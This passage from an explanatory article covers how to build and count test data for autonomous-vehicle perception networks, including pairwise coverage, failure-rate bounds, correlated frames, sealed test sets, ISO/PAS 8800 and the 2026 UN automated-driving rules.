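| Sensor fault | None, mud on the front camera, frozen front camera, half the lidar beams missing, camera turned by 1° | 5 |
| Person | Adult, child, cyclist, wheelchair user | 4 |
| Movement | From the left, from the right, from between parked cars | 3 |
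| Distance at first appearance | 15 m, 30 m, 45 m | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 3,600 combinations. Adding three kinds of clothing would make it 10,800.

Software can add most of the weather and faults to a clear recording, so not every combination needs its own drive. The other four factors have 144 combinations. Some of these are too dangerous to record with real people, so the team has to stage them with dummies on a test track or render them.

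The severity settings should be close to the point where the network starts to fail. In MSC-Bench, detectors still worked in simulated fog with 150 m visibility but did badly at 50 m. A test at 100 m would help find the limit, while one at 300 m would probably add nothing.

### Every pair of settings

Ten clips for each of the 3,600 combinations would make 36,000 clips, or 200 hours of driving. A data centre can replay that easily, but somebody has to produce and check the clips. Testers of ordinary software often reduce such lists by **pairwise coverage**, which requires every pair of settings to occur together in at least one test. With three factors of two settings each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

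| Test | Light | Weather | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Muddy |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Muddy |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Clean |

Night occurs with fog, night with mud, and fog with mud. The six factors in the larger example contain 238 pairs, which can be covered in 25 tests. That is the minimum, because each of the five kinds of weather must be tested with each of the five fault settings.

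But the four tests above never combine night, fog and mud, which is probably the worst case. Pairwise coverage relies on most failures coming from one or two settings, but losses of image quality can combine so that only three settings together cause a failure. Suppose a detector needs 15% of the normal contrast to find a pedestrian. Fog leaves 41%, a film of dirt leaves 50% and a dark coat leaves 67%. Any two of these together leave at least 20%, so the detector passes every pair. All three together leave 14%, so it misses the pedestrian.

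Covering every combination of three settings in the larger example would take at least 100 tests, still far fewer than 3,600. A team can also keep the 25 pairwise tests and add combinations according to risk, based on how often a situation occurs and how severe a failure in it would be. The risk of a child running out from between parked cars at night justifies extra clips even if the tests already cover every pair of settings involved.

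Testing one clip per combination reveals only severe weaknesses. If the network fails in 30% of all scenes with a given combination, it will pass a single clip 70% of the time but pass all of ten different clips only about 3% of the time. The team could run ten clips for each of the 25 combinations and focus the rest of its effort on the combinations with the most failures.

### What ordinary driving leaves out

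Dangerous combinations can take decades to record by driving around, although this method seems more objective than choosing combinations by hand. Suppose visibility is below 50 m in 0.1% of driving hours, and someone steps into the road less than 30 m ahead once in 100 hours. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 100,000 hours. A hundred test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would record one such case every 100 days and would need 82 years to record 300.

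Fleets also tend to avoid the conditions they most need to record. Waymo's flood restrictions, for example, were sensible, but they mean its cars will record fewer flooded roads.

Choosing which data to keep can make the gap worse. A car can't store everything, so it may save a clip only after hard braking or when the driver takes over. If the network misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, neither happens, and the car deletes the recording.

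Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. A fleet that large will encounter almost every driving condition at some point, but Tesla has told NHTSA that it couldn't consistently identify crashes in poor visibility. As an alternative to driving more, Abbaspour and colleagues describe software that plans collection drives to record the required conditions still missing from a dataset in as few kilometres as possible.

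A test set with many rare cases can't be used directly to estimate how often the network fails on the road. For that, the team has to weight each condition by its share of real driving. If condition $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of such encounters and the network fails in a share $p_k$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Suppose the network fails in 10 of 100 clips with thick fog and 9 of 900 clear ones, for an overall failure rate of 1.9%. If thick fog accounts for 0.1% of encounters on the road, the estimated failure rate on the road is 1.0%. That estimate would rise only to 1.1% if the network failed in every foggy clip. The team should therefore also report the result for each condition separately.

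### Three hundred passes

Now suppose version 8 passes all 300 of its clips. Its failure rate need not be zero, because it may have been lucky. If it fails in a share $p$ of all such situations, its chance of passing $n$ independent clips is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

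If a network passes all 300 clips, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. A network that fails in 1% of situations would pass all 300 about one time in 20, and one that fails in 0.5% would do so more than one time in five.

A failure raises the bound:

| Failures in 300 clips | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Clips needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 470 |
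| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 775 |

"Below 1%" is a weak claim for a safety function. If 1,000 pedestrians a day step off the kerb close to a fleet's vehicles, a failure rate of 1% means ten failures a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need to run three million independent clips without a failure. At 20 seconds each, those clips would last almost two years.

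The bound also applies only to the situations the team sampled. Three hundred clips recorded in Phoenix in summer support a claim about Phoenix in summer, but adding more such clips won't support any claim about snow. If software added the fog, the bound applies only to fog as that software simulates it. If an engineer picked the clips by hand, it is hard to say what they are a sample of, so the bound is at best a rough guide.

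### Sixty thousand frames

Counting each image in a clip as a separate test can make the upper bound on the error rate misleadingly low. For example, 300 clips of 200 frames contain 60,000 frames. If the network makes no error in any of them, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.005% when each frame counts as a test.

But neighbouring frames show the same pedestrian in the same coat in front of the same hedge. If the detector finds her in frame 80, it will very probably find her in frame 81 too, so the extra frame adds little. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

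$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number per clip, and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames of the same clip. It is 0 if an error in one frame has no bearing on the others and 1 if the frames of a clip always pass or fail together. With $\rho$ = 0.5,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60{,}000}{1+199\times 0.5} \approx 600$$

The upper bound is then 0.5% instead of 0.005%. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 60,000 frames are equivalent to fewer than 2,900 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 300, the number of clips.

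When no frame fails, the team can't estimate the correlation from the results because there are no errors to examine. The value of 0.5 is then an assumption, so counting clips is safer. Counting clips also suits the purpose better, because the team needs to know whether the car detects a pedestrian in time, not in what share of the images it does so.

Clips can also be correlated. Suppose the 300 clips come from 30 drives, ten from each, and clips from the same drive share a camera, road and lighting. If the correlation between clips from the same drive is 0.2, the 300 clips provide only as much information as about 107 independent clips, and the bound rises to 2.8%.

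Altered recordings are an even clearer case. The 144 basic recordings in the earlier example, each with 25 combinations of weather and faults, produce 3,600 clips. If the versions of one recording have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,600 clips provide about as much information as 277 independent clips. Altering recordings is good for finding out what makes the network fail, but it can't replace recording more pedestrians on more streets.

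### Tuning against the test

Suppose version 8 fails one of the 300 clips. The engineers find that a dark coat caused the miss and train version 9 on more dark coats. Version 9 passes all 300, but the engineers can't claim a failure rate below 1%, because they changed the network until it passed these particular clips. Version 9 may detect dark coats in general or only coats like that one.

Picking the version with the best score inflates the result, even if nobody looks at the clips. Suppose 20 versions would each pass 90% of all possible clips, with unrelated failures. On a test set of 300 clips, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, and the best will score about 93%. If the team picks that version and runs it on new clips, its score will probably fall back to about 90%, and the team may mistake the drop for a regression.

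Test clips can also end up in the training data by accident, as happened with the original WoodScape soiling images. Splitting the data by drive or place prevents this better than splitting it by image.

One remedy is a **sealed test set**. People outside the development team keep the recordings and report only whether a version passed. Each additional attempt still makes a pass weaker evidence, because a bad version has another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total chance of passing a bad version at 5% over ten attempts, each attempt may have only a 0.5% chance of doing so. The bound then becomes 5.3/$n$, so 300 clips support "below 1.8%" instead of "below 1%". This calculation assumes that the developers learn only whether each version passed. Once they know which clips failed, there is no such simple correction.

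A team can also **rotate** its recordings. Every few months, it moves some sealed clips to the open library, where engineers may study them, and seals new clips in their place. The cleanest evidence comes from **fresh field data**, recorded after the team has frozen the software, because engineers can't have tuned the network to it. This data is slow and expensive to prepare because people have to label every new batch.

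New recordings make it harder to compare versions. If version 7 scored 92% on last winter's clips and version 8 scores 89% on this winter's, the score may have dropped only because the new clips are harder. Keeping a set of clips unchanged avoids this problem, and it is the only way to catch a regression on a case the team has already fixed.

The team can keep a fixed, open library for regression tests and also run versions 7 and 8 on each new sealed set, so the two are still compared on identical data. Replaying recordings takes little effort once they are labeled. But the team shouldn't quote the pass rate on the fixed library as evidence of safety, because it has spent years fixing exactly those cases.

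Recordings of field failures are especially scarce, and the team needs them for both training and testing. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers collect the network's mistakes, correct the labels, retrain the network and release it again. Once a recording has been used for training, testing on it can show that the network has learned that case, but not whether it can handle similar ones. When several similar failures occur, the team can train on some and keep the rest aside for testing.

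### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of test data

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, turns some of this into formal requirements. Hawkins (2025) works through them using a network that detects traffic signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body.

Developers have to define how they collect, check and maintain their datasets. They also have to analyse which gaps in the data could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and trace each data requirement to the safety requirement it serves. For test cases, ISO/PAS 8800 refers to methods from ISO 26262: analysing the requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience. Every test case needs pass and fail criteria, and developers have to test both the component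 and the complete system.

None of the requirements that Hawkins reproduces sets a minimum number of recordings or a permitted failure rate, so developers have to derive these themselves. In his example, a safety analysis determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. If it may miss one and there are 400 stop signs over that distance, the permitted failure rate is 0.25%. Showing with 95% confidence that the car's failure rate is no higher than this takes 1,200 independent signs without a miss.

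The example then requires the network to correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m. At 50 km/h and twelve frames a second, the car records about 70 frames over that distance, so the network may miss the sign in three or four of them. That is harmless if every sign is missed in only a few frames. But errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the network could also meet the requirement while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. A test of this requirement should therefore count missed signs as well as missed frames. Hawkins does say that the system's designers can specify in how many frames each sign must be detected.

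A second requirement limits false detections, and a third is that the network must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. The limit on false detections is ambiguous. If it means that the network must report no stop sign in 99% of the images without one, the network could report a false stop sign about every eight seconds and still pass. Software that runs after the network would have to filter these out. Hawkins combines all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and adds that the developers have to justify this number.

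The network must reach that score under varying conditions:

- four levels each of rain and fog,
- four settings for the angle of glare,
- three each for ambient light, for how much of the sign is hidden and for how badly it is damaged.

These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The example uses about 52,000 images with 43 classes of sign and sets aside 20% for internal tests, which leaves about six test images per combination across all classes. Counting each class separately gives more than 74,000 combinations, so even the full set has too few images to cover them all. Some of these combinations are not viable, but the requirement is still hard to meet.

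The developers in the example found they had too few images of heavy rain, so they made more. They used generative models for rain and glare and simple formulas for fog, then checked random samples. Their images came from Germany but the car was meant for Britain, so they removed the signs that don't exist on British roads, though removing signs can't add the British ones that German roads lack.

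Hawkins handles the independence of test data well. Developers use 20 per cent of the images to choose between many trained candidates, so the chosen candidate's score on those images is probably too high. The final verification uses a separate dataset made by people who took no part in the development. They add images at the extremes of each range and combinations known to be hard for people or earlier systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Hawkins says that training data should contain equal numbers of each kind of sign, but verification data should not.

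The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. The stated aim was for it to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze limit alone can't show whether it does, because the developers would need people's results on the same images for comparison. They would also have to convert the haze level into a visibility in metres before anyone could use it to restrict the ODD.

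Still, finding the limit is useful. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell those responsible for the surrounding system about any part of the input range where the network doesn't meet its requirements. The system's developers can then have the software reject images that are too hazy and bring the car to a safe state. This only works if the car recognises the haze in time, an ability that NHTSA is examining at Tesla.

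### The UN rules of June 2026

A test set also has to convince people outside the company. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. One is UN Regulation No. 185, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies the other as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would presumably fall outside both, because its driver has to watch the road.

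GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describe what manufacturers have to do:

- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system,
- test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads,
- show that their test environments, including virtual tools, are credible,
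- present a safety case,
- monitor the cars after release and report on their performance,
- equip them to record safety-relevant data.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). For the pedestrian at dusk, it might include the claim that the car detects people in fog when visibility is as low as 100 m. Replay results would support that claim. The manufacturer would also have to show that its artificial fog is similar enough to real fog, since altered recordings presumably count as a virtual tool too.

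There is no official set of fog recordings that every car must pass. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

That choice makes sense because manufacturers would tune their networks to any published set of clips, just as a development team tunes to its own, and a pass would soon prove little. But without a common test, an authority has to judge whether each manufacturer picked the right recordings and counted them properly. An auditor who accepts 60,000 frames as 60,000 independent tests will accept a bound on the failure rate that is a hundred times too low.

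According to UN News, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Replay can't establish this, and road tests take a long time to. Tesla puts the US average at about one collision with an airbag deployment per 699,000 miles. By the same rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 2.1 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than that average. Strictly speaking, it would have to start again after every software change. This is one argument for monitoring the cars after release.

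According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document for both sets of rules covers performance in "nominal, critical, and failure situations", along with the credibility of simulations and confirmatory tests. Sensor faults would count as failure situations. Under China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, a car that drives itself but may ask a person to take over must aim to stop safely at the roadside if that person doesn't respond. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, the car must at least stop within its lane, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Replay can test whether the software recognises the failure, but not whether the car then reaches the roadside.

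In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals six months to object to UN Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than a fifth of them object. Countries that object or opt out in time don't have to apply it. UN News had expected the UN rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which was wrong for this regulation.

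GTR No. 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States. The vote established the regulation immediately, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing.

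| Rules | Status | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Established by the vote of 24 June 2026 | None in common, each country decides |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections | About 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries object |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026 | 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types, 1 July 2028 for all |

Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards "in the coming years". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the US regulator NHTSA asked in July for comments on topics for new voluntary guidance. It also reports that the UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both sets of rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.
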